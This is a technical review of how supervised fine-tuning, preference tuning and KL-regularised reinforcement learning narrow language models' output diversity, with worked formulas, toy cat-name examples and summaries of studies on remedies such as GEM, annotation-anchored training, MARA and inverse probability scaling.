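The comparison between Think and Instruct doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. If the base model's variety is 100, it fell to 38 during Think's SFT and then rose to 62 during Instruct's. The 38 per cent loss in the table is the net result of both rounds, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained the base model on Instruct's data alone. The wider range of sources is a plausible cause of the rise in the second round, but retraining an already narrowed model may have effects of its own.

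The researchers used a temperature of 0.6 for every model, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. At its recommended settings, the base model's average distance was 0.37 instead of 0.32, so the test somewhat understated its normal variety. That difference is far too small to explain a loss of 62 per cent. They ran this check only on the base model, so it doesn't show how much variety the tuned models would regain at a higher temperature. All the models were the same size and came from one family.

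### Where other studies locate the loss

Other studies disagree about which stage reduces variety most. *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) tracked story writing through the stages of OLMo models and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found the steepest drop at DPO. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that answers from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 pipelines were already strikingly similar after SFT, and suggests that the similarity may predate tuning. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) confirmed that SFT narrows output across several model families.

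*I've Seen How This Goes* found that OLMo 2's output variety fell at every stage, from the base model through SFT and DPO to RLVR. It measures variety by how hard each new answer is for a language model to predict given the earlier ones, which requires no embeddings. The researchers chose their three comparisons between stages in advance, and all three were statistically significant on two sets of prompts. Variety does not always fall at every stage, since Olmo 3 Think regained a little in its last one.

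Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, distinguish variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and find that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. For example, a model may give "big" and "large" similar probabilities in every sentence yet always tell the same story. Variety in its predictions for the first word alone may be enough to produce very different stories.

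*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measures variety at the token level using the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. In one comparison, the branching factor was 2.35 after SFT and fell by similar amounts with DPO (to 2.17) and PPO (to 2.19). Iterative DPO, which repeats the procedure in rounds, avoided part of the fall. The stage with the largest effect varied with the training recipe and the size of the model, so there is probably no single stage that always reduces variety the most.

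### Separating removed errors from lost alternatives

Variety is not useful when a base model gives 16 different answers to a sum and 15 are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore used six tasks with automatic checks and measured the embedding distance among all the answers and among only the correct ones. If tuning only removes errors, the distance among all answers falls and the distance among correct answers stays the same. If tuning also makes correct answers more alike, both distances fall.

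The table gives their figures for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in variety among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers, which shows roughly how much of the fall remains when incorrect answers are excluded.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
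| MATH algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On HumanEval, nearly all the lost variety was among programs that didn't work, while on IFEval nearly all of it was among answers that met the requirements. The paper's text gives a somewhat lower figure for IFEval, with 83 per cent of the loss among correct answers, and 57 to 64 per cent for the three mathematics tasks. Its figure for MBPP, 38 per cent, doesn't match the paper's table and may be the share of the loss among incorrect answers instead.

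These shares are also approximate because the distance among correct answers can be measured only on prompts that a model got right at least twice. A weak base model does this mostly on easy prompts, so the comparison is partly between easy prompts and harder ones. The problem is worst for HumanEval, where the base model rarely succeeded.

The same method shows that RL-Zero training can make correct answers more alike even when overall variety does not fall. One of the six models, which was trained longer on code, learned to solve about two-thirds of the HumanEval problems. Its overall distance was 0.44, slightly above the base model's, but the distance among its correct programs was 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the base model.

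Even when a task has one right answer, variety among the correct solutions matters if a program samples many answers and takes a majority vote. On GSM8K, a vote among 16 answers raised the base model from 56 to 80 per cent, but raised Think by only 0.4 points, partly because Think was already at 93 per cent. Algebra allows a fairer comparison, because Think without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model both scored about 49 per cent at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model had twice the variety among its correct answers and gained 15 points from voting, against 7 for Think.

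Another measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that as SFT improved pass@1, pass@k quickly deteriorated, and later reinforcement learning did not restore it. In the Olmo 3 results, pass@16 did not always fall. In geometry it rose from 50 per cent for the base model to 60 for Think and 63 for Instruct, but on TruthfulQA it fell from 28.5 per cent to about 19 for both. A model that settles on one answer benefits less from further attempts, and if that answer is a misconception, it repeats the mistake.

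### Variety among answers good enough to use

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue that variety matters only among answers that meet some standard of quality. Their measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid answers divided by the number of attempts. If a base model writes 32 programs and 8 of them work, each doing something different, it scores 8/32, or 0.25. If a tuned model also writes 32 programs and 24 of them work but do only 12 different things, it scores 12/32, or 0.375, even though more of its working programs are duplicates.

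They tested this on 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which specified the input but let the model decide what to do with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same outputs on every test. This method needs no embeddings or AI judge, but a program can be valid without doing anything useful.

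On this measure, tuned models scored higher than base models, and models trained with reinforcement learning scored clearly higher than SFT models. DPO models did not differ significantly from SFT models. Among valid programs, the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates than the SFT models. They still scored higher because they wrote many more valid programs.

Karouzos and colleagues also found that correct answers became more alike, but the two papers count different things. A programmer who generates 32 candidates and discards the broken ones benefits from having more distinct working programs. If 32 people each ask once and use what they get, duplicates matter more, because many of those people will end up with the same program.

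The evidence for creative writing is weaker. Shypula and colleagues had an AI judge rate the quality of each story and the difference between pairs of stories, then multiplied each pair's difference by both quality ratings. They report that preference tuning raised this combined score well above SFT's, but the difference is hardly visible in their raw scores. Averaged over three styles of prompt, DPO clearly beat SFT in only one of four pairs of Tülu models, the smaller Tülu 2, where the score rose from 12.3 to 13.4. All the Tülu models scored above their base models, but Meta's chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 scored below their base models.

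The combined score can barely change even when quality and variety change a lot. When the prompt contained no examples, the judge rated stories from the SFT version of Tülu 3 with eight billion parameters at 59 out of 100 for quality and 60 for difference from one another. After DPO, quality rose to 89 and difference fell to 31, but the combined score fell only from 19.8 to 18.1.

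## How training on demonstrations narrows a model's outputs

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on one answer to each prompt, raising that answer's probability. This lowers the total probability of all other answers, because probabilities add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss does not distinguish good alternatives from bad ones.

### What one training step does

If training could directly adjust the scores s(w) behind the token probabilities P(w), one step of size η would change them as follows:

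demonstrated token: s(w) rises by η × (1 − P(w))

every other token: s(w) falls by η × P(w)

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four tokens whose probabilities are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. If the demonstration contains the third token and η is 1, that token's score rises by 0.8, and the other three fall by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, which also total 0.8.

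Li and colleagues object to two features of this update. First, it lowers the probability of every alternative, even sensible ones. If the demonstration is "I like coffee", the update also makes "tea" less likely. Second, it has no natural stopping point, because the loss can keep falling until the demonstrated token has all the probability.

### A prompt with five good answers

Suppose a user asks for a cat's name. The base model offers one of five good names 80 per cent of the time and a useless reply otherwise. Each reply counts as a single token, and the table shows the probabilities after ten steps with η = 1.

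| Reply | Base model | Trained on Luna only | Trained on all five names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 30% | 92% | 21% |
| Milo | 20% | 2% | 20% |
| Cleo | 15% | 2% | 19% |
| Felix | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| Pepper | 5% | 1% | 15% |
| Useless reply | 20% | 2% | 7% |

When the five names appear equally often, the average change in a reply's score is η times the difference between its share of the demonstrations and its current probability (share minus probability). Pepper makes up 20 per cent of the demonstrations but has a probability of only 5 per cent, so its score rises. Luna's score falls because its probability is above 20 per cent. With more training, each name's probability would approach 20 per cent and the useless reply's would approach zero. Training with cross-entropy therefore moves the model towards the proportions in the data rather than towards a single answer, and it narrows the model's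 outputs when the demonstrations have little variety.

Real datasets rarely contain five answers to the same prompt, but a model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one also changes its answers to similar ones. The diversity of its outputs therefore depends on the variety across many related demonstrations. Springer, Advani and colleagues tested this in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) with three sets of about 200,000 short stories, which covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. They trained a 2.5-billion-parameter model on each set and had an AI judge label the topics of the stories it then wrote. Models trained on stories with fewer topics wrote stories with less varied topics.

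Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing to two causes. A model can forget alternatives it learned in pretraining, as when training on demonstrations that suggest the name Luna makes it forget Milo. It can also ignore rare patterns in the demonstrations. If one demonstration in fifty suggests Pepper, a short training run may teach the model only the common names.

### A misattributed case from 2022

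*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher at the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early account of this narrowing, but it attributed the behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to the wrong training method. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, an older base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. text-davinci-002 also answered "Are bugs real?" in nearly the same words every time. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

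The post's original title attributed all this to RLHF. The researcher added a correction after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on highly rated answers from other models. OpenAI did use RLHF to train the model's successor, text-davinci-003.

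*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up also from Conjecture, found that text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, neither the base model nor the tuned models had consistently more varied predictions. Another of the original examples, a story whose narrator kept leaving early, also appeared in an untuned model, though at a low temperature. The follow-up suggests that the KL penalty in RLHF, which ordinary SFT usually lacks, may protect variety.

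The follow-up was a small, informal test, and it acknowledges that OpenAI's later report on GPT-4 showed RLHF making predictions more concentrated. One commenter objected that the test measured only the spread of next-token probabilities, which can stay wide even if the model ends every story with a wedding. The commenter had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than those of text-davinci-002.

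The case shows that a model can become very repetitive without RLHF as its last training step, but it doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause or prove that SFT alone was responsible. Other models wrote some of the demonstrations for text-davinci-002, and if any of those models had been through RLHF, SFT could have passed on their output patterns. To attribute a behaviour to a training step, researchers need copies of the model from before and after that step, and they need to know where the data came from. Olmo 3 later provided both, and the share of the lost diversity that came from SFT differed between its Think and Instruct versions.

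### Larger models and larger datasets

Springer and colleagues tested whether larger models keep more variety, as they might because they learn more in pretraining. They asked Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion for stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge then labelled each story with one word for each of eight attributes, such as genre, location and the main character's name. They measured variety by semantic entropy, which is zero if every story gets the same label and rises as the labels spread over more possibilities.

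The variety of stories increased with model size in base models but decreased with size in tuned models. Tuned models still wrote less varied stories than base models when asked to brainstorm first or to write several different stories at once. The tuned models, however, were the companies' released assistants, which had been through preference training as well as SFT.

The researchers pretrained three models and tuned them on about 940,000 examples from Tülu 3 to isolate the effect of SFT. The last row of the table shows their remedy, annotation-anchored training.

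| Semantic entropy of stories | 0.6 billion parameters | 1 billion | 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| After ordinary SFT | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| After annotation-anchored training | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |

SFT clearly reduced variety at every size. The loss was larger in the two bigger models, but all the tuned models ended with nearly the same variety, so these figures don't reproduce the steady decline with size in the released assistants. The range of sizes may be too small to show that decline.

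Training on more SFT examples reduced variety further, as did any change that made a model fit the SFT data more closely. Springer and colleagues think this explains the effect of model size, because a larger model is better at matching the demonstrations, including their lack of variety.

Their remedy separates choosing what to write about from writing it. During pretraining, each passage is preceded by short tags that give details such as its topic, location and named people. During SFT, each answer also has tags, but they do not count towards the loss, so training has little direct effect on how the model chooses them. In use, the model first generates tags and then an answer that fits them. An ordinary SFT model wrote about a young girl named Alice in a tiny cottage, while a model trained this way produced tags for Baghdad and the name Mir Hussein, then wrote about a young woman named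 Amira who is drawn to a shadowy figure.

In the largest model, the method recovered about 85 per cent of the variety that SFT had removed. Based on the figures in the table, it recovered about 73 per cent in the smallest model and 56 per cent in the middle one. Average scores on knowledge and reasoning tests stayed within about 1.5 points of those for ordinary SFT.

The story results may somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the tags vary locations and characters, which are also what the measure counts. The same AI model also wrote the tags, labelled the stories and judged their quality. But the method also increased variety on three sets of ordinary prompts, which the researchers scored with embeddings. The need for tagged pretraining data is a bigger obstacle. When the researchers applied the method to a billion-parameter model with ordinary pretraining, semantic entropy rose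 only from 6.64 to 7.06. A developer therefore can't get the full benefit by adding tags to an existing model.

### The effect of the chat template

If every demonstration contains a chat template's turn markers, the model may learn to narrow its answers mainly when those markers are present. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, tested this by giving five tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, keeping the weights and everything else the same.

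The plain instruction produced more variety than the templated prompt in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. For one set of story openings, the average embedding distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations doubled from 0.19 with the template to 0.38 without it. When the researchers asked for random news, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, whereas the plain one also produced sport, health and politics. Simple labels such as "User" and "Assistant" alone caused some of the narrowing, and raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present.

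Some of the variety that users no longer see after SFT remains in the model's weights, but the usual way of prompting rarely brings it out.

But leaving out the template makes the model worse at some tasks. Yun and colleagues tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on chat-formatted examples and then tested it with plain prompts. Without the template, its score on school arithmetic fell from 39 to 24 per cent, and it followed precise instructions about half as often. It did better at programming and at one set of factual questions. Since the diversity scores ignore quality, some of the extra variety probably came from worse answers.

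Training without the template worked better. A model tuned on plain instructions gave more varied output than the templated model on eight of nine tasks, and scored 44 per cent on the arithmetic. It also won more comparisons when a reward model picked its best answer from several. The model was small, and a commercial assistant needs some way to distinguish the user's words from its own, but the result suggests that a model can learn to follow instructions with less of the narrowing that comes with the template.

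### Loss functions that preserve variety

Developers can also change the loss. Li and colleagues propose taking probability mainly from the most likely alternatives to the demonstrated token, and taking less once the demonstrated token is the most likely one. Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), does this gradually by replacing P(w) in the update rule with the probability that w would have at a lower temperature, usually 0.7. This gives likely tokens more weight and unlikely ones less. In the first step of training on Luna, Pepper's score would fall by about 0.03 instead of 0.05.

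Li and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on answers from a mix of models, once with GEM and once with ordinary cross-entropy. The entropy of the model's output was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. Both versions solved about 33 per cent of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, but with 100 attempts at each problem the GEM model solved 82.5 per cent and the cross-entropy model 75.5 per cent. The extra variety included correct programs that cross-entropy training had made unlikely.

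Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to applying cross-entropy to the model's output at a lower temperature, such as 0.7. A fully trained GEM model would then match the data at 0.7 and be more varied than the data at 1. If 90 per cent of demonstrations gave one answer and 10 per cent another, the model would give them about 82 and 18 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. A fully trained SFT model would do the same at a temperature of about 1.4. In practice, SFT stops long before the model fully fits the data, so the two methods produce different models. If all the demonstrations give the same answer, GEM only slows the model's approach to that answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, TOFU, gives extra weight to demonstrated tokens that the model still assigns a low probability, so that it also learns rare patterns.

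Encouraging variety at every token can do harm where only one token is right, such as a digit in a sum. In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) therefore encourage variety only where the two or three most likely tokens leave enough probability for others. They tuned two models on mathematics with several loss functions, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each tuned version. The table shows average scores on eight mathematics tests after both stages.

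| Loss used in SFT | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 35.7 | 56.0 |
| GEM | 32.7 | 55.5 |
| SED-SFT | 37.7 | 57.2 |

GEM made the Llama model's answers more varied than cross-entropy did, but its scores after reinforcement learning were lower, so more variety after SFT does not guarantee a better final result. SED-SFT's advantage is also fragile. Of the six settings that Chen and colleagues tried on the Llama model, two scored below cross-entropy and two scored about the same.

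### When fine-tuning restores variety

Ordinary SFT can also make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people by how often two independent answers to the same question match. For a distribution π, this collision probability is

C(π) = Σ π(y)²

Their collision ratio R is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two people's answers match. R is 1 if the model is as varied as people are, above 1 if it is too repetitive and below 1 if it is too varied. If cat owners chose the five names equally often, two owners' answers would match 20 per cent of the time. Two answers from the model trained only on Luna would match about 84 per cent of the time, so R would be about 4.2.

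They trained four small, already tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer to a question. Before this training, three of the models were too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to 1, but small training sets made it more repetitive, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. With more than roughly 3,000 training examples, all four models were within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys. The final ratios were nearly as good when measured against respondents whose answers the researchers had kept out of training.

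They also trained the models on people's solutions to programming problems, and measured variety by similarity of program structure instead of exact matches. Two models' solutions started out more varied than the human programmers' solutions, and the other two models' solutions started out less varied. All four models moved towards the human level.

Small datasets can narrow a model even when they are unbiased. Suppose several training runs each see one cat name, drawn at random from the five. Averaged over the runs, every name gets its fair share, but each individual model repeats the one it saw. More data reduce this problem, and Skobelev and colleagues prove a limit on what remains:

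|C(model) − C(people)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model)

The KL term here is how far the model's cross-entropy on new human answers exceeds its lowest possible value. If it is 0.01, the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. This bound is useful for short answers such as survey choices. In long texts, the divergence adds up over the tokens, and once it passes 1 the bound no longer rules out any difference between the two probabilities.

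Springer and colleagues started from varied base models, used instruction data with a narrower range of content, and found that training on more examples reduced variety. Skobelev and colleagues mostly started from repetitive models and used many people's answers to the same questions. They found that training on enough examples brought variety to the human level. These results are compatible, because in both cases more training brought the model closer to its data.

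SFT should therefore narrow a model's outputs when the demonstrations contain fewer alternatives than the model already offers, or are too few to represent the alternatives. It should widen them when a repetitive model learns from a large, varied sample of people. Matching people's variety is not always the aim, since people also give wrong answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that preference training, by contrast, need not match the variety of any group of people even with unlimited data, because its best solution depends on the reward and the reference model.

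## Why maximising a reward concentrates the outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback does not require the model to match the proportions of answers in a set of demonstrations. A few lines of algebra show which distribution of answers maximises its objective.

### The best distribution under the KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

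Now multiply each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Rearranged, this gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting that in place of the reward makes the reference probabilities cancel:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this exact solution to obtain DPO. The solution resembles the formula for sampling temperature, with the reward in place of the token's score and β in place of T.

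Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.2, training with β = 0.5 makes the higher-reward answer about 1.5 times as likely as the other, a split of 60 to 40. With β = 0.05, it becomes about 55 times as likely, a split of 98 to 2. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that labellers choose the higher-reward answer only about 55 per cent of the time. A β of 1 would reproduce that 55 to 45 split, and any smaller β exaggerates it. A small β can therefore turn a slight preference among labellers, such as one for familiar wording, into a near certainty in the output.

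If two answers have the same reward, the exponential equals 1, so their probabilities keep their starting ratio whatever β is. The table applies the formula to the earlier request for a cat's name. A useless reply earns 0 and a good name earns 1, except in the last two columns, where Luna earns 1.2.

| Reply | Reference model | Equal rewards, β = 0.05 | Luna 1.2, β = 0.5 | Luna 1.2, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
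| Luna | 30% | 37.5% | 45.9% | 97.0% |
| Milo | 20% | 25.0% | 20.5% | 1.2% |
| Cleo | 15% | 18.8% | 15.4% | 0.9% |
| Felix | 10% | 12.5% | 10.3% | 0.6% |
| Pepper | 5% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Useless reply | 20% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% |

If all the good names earn the same reward, training removes the useless replies but doesn't change how common the good names are relative to each other, so Pepper is still six times rarer than Luna. If Luna earns a slightly higher reward and β is low, the other good names almost disappear too.

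### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue from this formula that the loss of variety comes from the objective itself, not from a failure of the training algorithm. Since J differs from −β KL(π ‖ π*) only by a constant, every increase in J brings the model closer to π*. If π* puts nearly all its probability on one answer, better optimisation, more computing power and cleaner data will only bring the model closer to giving that answer nearly every time.

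They identify two common settings that produce such a target. In one, β is small and rewards vary. In the other, rewards are equal but the reference model strongly favours some correct answers, as can happen in mathematics when every correct solution earns 1. The second setting is a weaker explanation of lost variety, because the target's mix of correct answers is exactly as varied as the reference model's, so the objective preserves existing narrowness without adding to it.

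A rare answer can overtake a common one only if its reward is higher by enough. The two become equally likely when

r₂ − r₁ = β × ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a common answer had a reward of 0.75 and one about seven times rarer had a reward of 1. By the formula, the two should be equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and the simulated policy produced the common answer more often at 0.15 and the rarer one more often at 0.10. Because the two are about equally likely only near β ≈ 0.132, a developer who raises β to get more variety may instead get mostly the common answer, which has the lower reward.

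### The guarantee that no answer disappears

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) use the same formula to conclude that one of their models can't collapse onto a few outputs. They train this model to write subtly wrong reasoning steps and another to catch them, with a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness in both objectives. They base their conclusion on a proof that if the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero, so does the best policy, since an exponential is always positive.

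The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can still be too small to matter. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that start out equally likely and whose rewards differ by 0.1. They set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001, a value they describe as common. The better answer becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so even a billion billion samples would almost certainly not include the second answer. Juneja and colleagues themselves note that the policy concentrates on the highest-value answers as the penalty's weight approaches zero.

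The guarantee also adds little, because a language model gives every token some probability even without a KL penalty. Nucleus sampling then discards the least likely tokens.

### Why forward KL is not a cure

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL. It averages over the trained model's answers, so it penalises answers that are unlikely under the reference model but does not directly penalise the trained model for ceasing to give some answers. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers and becomes large if any of them are very unlikely under the trained model. Many researchers therefore expect minimising the reverse KL to concentrate the trained model on one peak of the reference distribution, and minimising the forward KL to make it cover all the peaks.

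GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this intuition comes from fitting a simple shape, such as a single bell curve, to a distribution with several peaks. A flexible model can match all the peaks under either measure. What matters is which distribution is best once the reward is included, and with a forward penalty it is

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two equally likely answers with a reward gap of 0.2, the penalties give these splits:

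| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 0.05 | 98 / 2 | 89 / 11 |
| 0.001 | 100 / almost 0 | 99.75 / 0.25 |

Forward KL concentrates the output much less when β is small, but does not stop the concentration. Answers with equal rewards have equal denominators, so they keep their starting ratio here too, and Luna stays six times as common as Pepper.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows why the forward KL penalty reduces diversity less. With this penalty, the objective is the ordinary reward plus a term for imitating the reference model's answers. That term is in effect supervised fine-tuning on what the model used to write, so it preserves the model's earlier alternatives, including bad ones.

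Experiments have not settled whether forward or reverse KL is better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that reverse KL worked better when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the output too random. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) used forward KL to limit the size of each update, and got steadier training but a lower final score. By contrast, *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) reports that a suitable divergence, computed on samples from the initial model, improved both pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics and database queries.

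*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalties on a controlled task with many correct answers. Forward KL, reverse KL, a blend of the two and an entropy bonus each either lost some correctness or moved further from the reference model's mix of correct answers than the paper's own penalty did. GX-Chen and colleagues show algebraically that an entropy bonus, which directly rewards randomness, flattens the reference distribution. This makes rare answers more likely, both good and bad.

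### Changing the reward so that good answers tie

GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the reward, in a method they call Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). The developer sets a threshold for a good answer. In each batch, the program picks as its anchor, z, the good answer that the reference model finds most likely. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β × ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

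Answers below the threshold keep their ordinary rewards. In the formula for the best policy, the bonus exactly cancels an answer's low reference probability, so every good answer has the same weight as the anchor. With β = 0.05 and Luna as the anchor, Pepper's reward rises only from 1 to 1.09, but the best policy now gives each of the five names 20 per cent of the time.

In their first test of this, the researchers asked a three-billion-parameter Qwen model for a random whole number, either 1 or 2. Both numbers earned the full reward if the format was right. Under ordinary training with various values of β, all but one of the runs that learned the task ended up always giving the same number. With MARA, many runs gave 1 and 2 almost equally often and still got the format right.

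In a harder test, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on user requests from WildChat, with a reward model scoring its answers. They then sampled ten answers per prompt for a set of open-ended prompts. RLOO is another reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

| | Training reward | Reward from a second model | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers out of ten |
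|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased variety of wording, but variety of meaning remained lower than before training. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward version shows a noticeable gain. One likely reason is that MARA gives equal weight to good texts rather than to ideas, so a hundred good rewordings of one story together get a hundred times the weight of another story with only one version. It also treats everything above the threshold as equally good, so the choice of threshold matters.

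They also applied MARA to a model that designs drug molecules, where developers want many different candidates. With 10,000 evaluations, MARA found on average 6,834 unique molecules above a reward of 0.8 on one task, against 6,569 for the standard method. However, its molecules covered slightly fewer structural groups.

### The pull from expected reward

The formula for π* describes where training should end, but not how a model gets there. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, examine the path and locate the problem in the average reward itself. A model learns from the answers it samples, and so it gets more training signal from answers that it already gives often. If p_i is the probability of answer i and a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, its score changes at the rate p_i × a_i. The ratio of two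 answers therefore changes as

d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

In the cat-name example with equal rewards, the average reward starts at 0.8, so each good name has an advantage of 0.2. Luna's score initially rises at a rate of 0.06 and Pepper's at 0.01. If training follows this equation until useless replies have fallen from 20 to 1 per cent, Luna's share rises from 30 to about 53 per cent. Luna goes from being six times as likely as Pepper to about 16 times as likely.

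Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable, but in their equation the pull towards it weakens as bad answers disappear, because the remaining answers all earn close to the average reward. The pull stops once every answer earns exactly the average. The equation therefore supports expecting substantial drift while the model is still correcting its mistakes, but complete collapse among equally good answers could take far longer than any real training run.

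It also describes only the reward term. Sinha and colleagues say that a KL penalty opposes the pressure and needs careful tuning. The penalty also makes the reference model's way of splitting probability among equally good answers the single best one, and pulls the model back towards it. Without the penalty, every split scores the same, so nothing in the objective corrects a drift. The pull is weak when β is small, and many developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out.

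One remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each answer's reward by the answer's probability. This cancels the advantage of being common, so training leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Five cat names with equal rewards would each have a probability of 20 per cent. In practice, the program estimates an answer's probability from its share of a sampled group, and sets a minimum for the estimate so that rare answers don't cause huge updates.

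The method was tested on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles whose valid answers can all be listed. The test measured the share of those answers that a trained four-billion-parameter model found.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit some data | 16% | 44% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Logical expressions that fit some observations | 9.5% | 61% |

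These are large gains, but the setting suits the method because the program could check whether two graphs were the same. Deciding whether two essays make the same point is much harder. The results also depended on the group size and minimum probability the researchers chose, with the share on the causal task ranging from 18 to 44 per cent.

Rewards learned from human comparisons pose another problem because they have no fixed zero. Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in the Bradley-Terry model, but it changes the proportions in which outputs are produced. Two outputs with rewards of 1 and 2 would be split 33 to 67, while rewards of 11 and 12 would give 48 to 52. Inverse probability scaling therefore suits tasks with an automatic check more naturally, since zero has a clear meaning there.

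### Chance in small samples

Training uses only a handful of sampled answers to each prompt, not the model's full distribution. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can remove good answers even when they all start out equally likely. One correct answer happens to appear more often in a batch, so it receives more reinforcement and appears more often in the next. In a small simulation with three correct answers and no KL penalty, the policy collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three.

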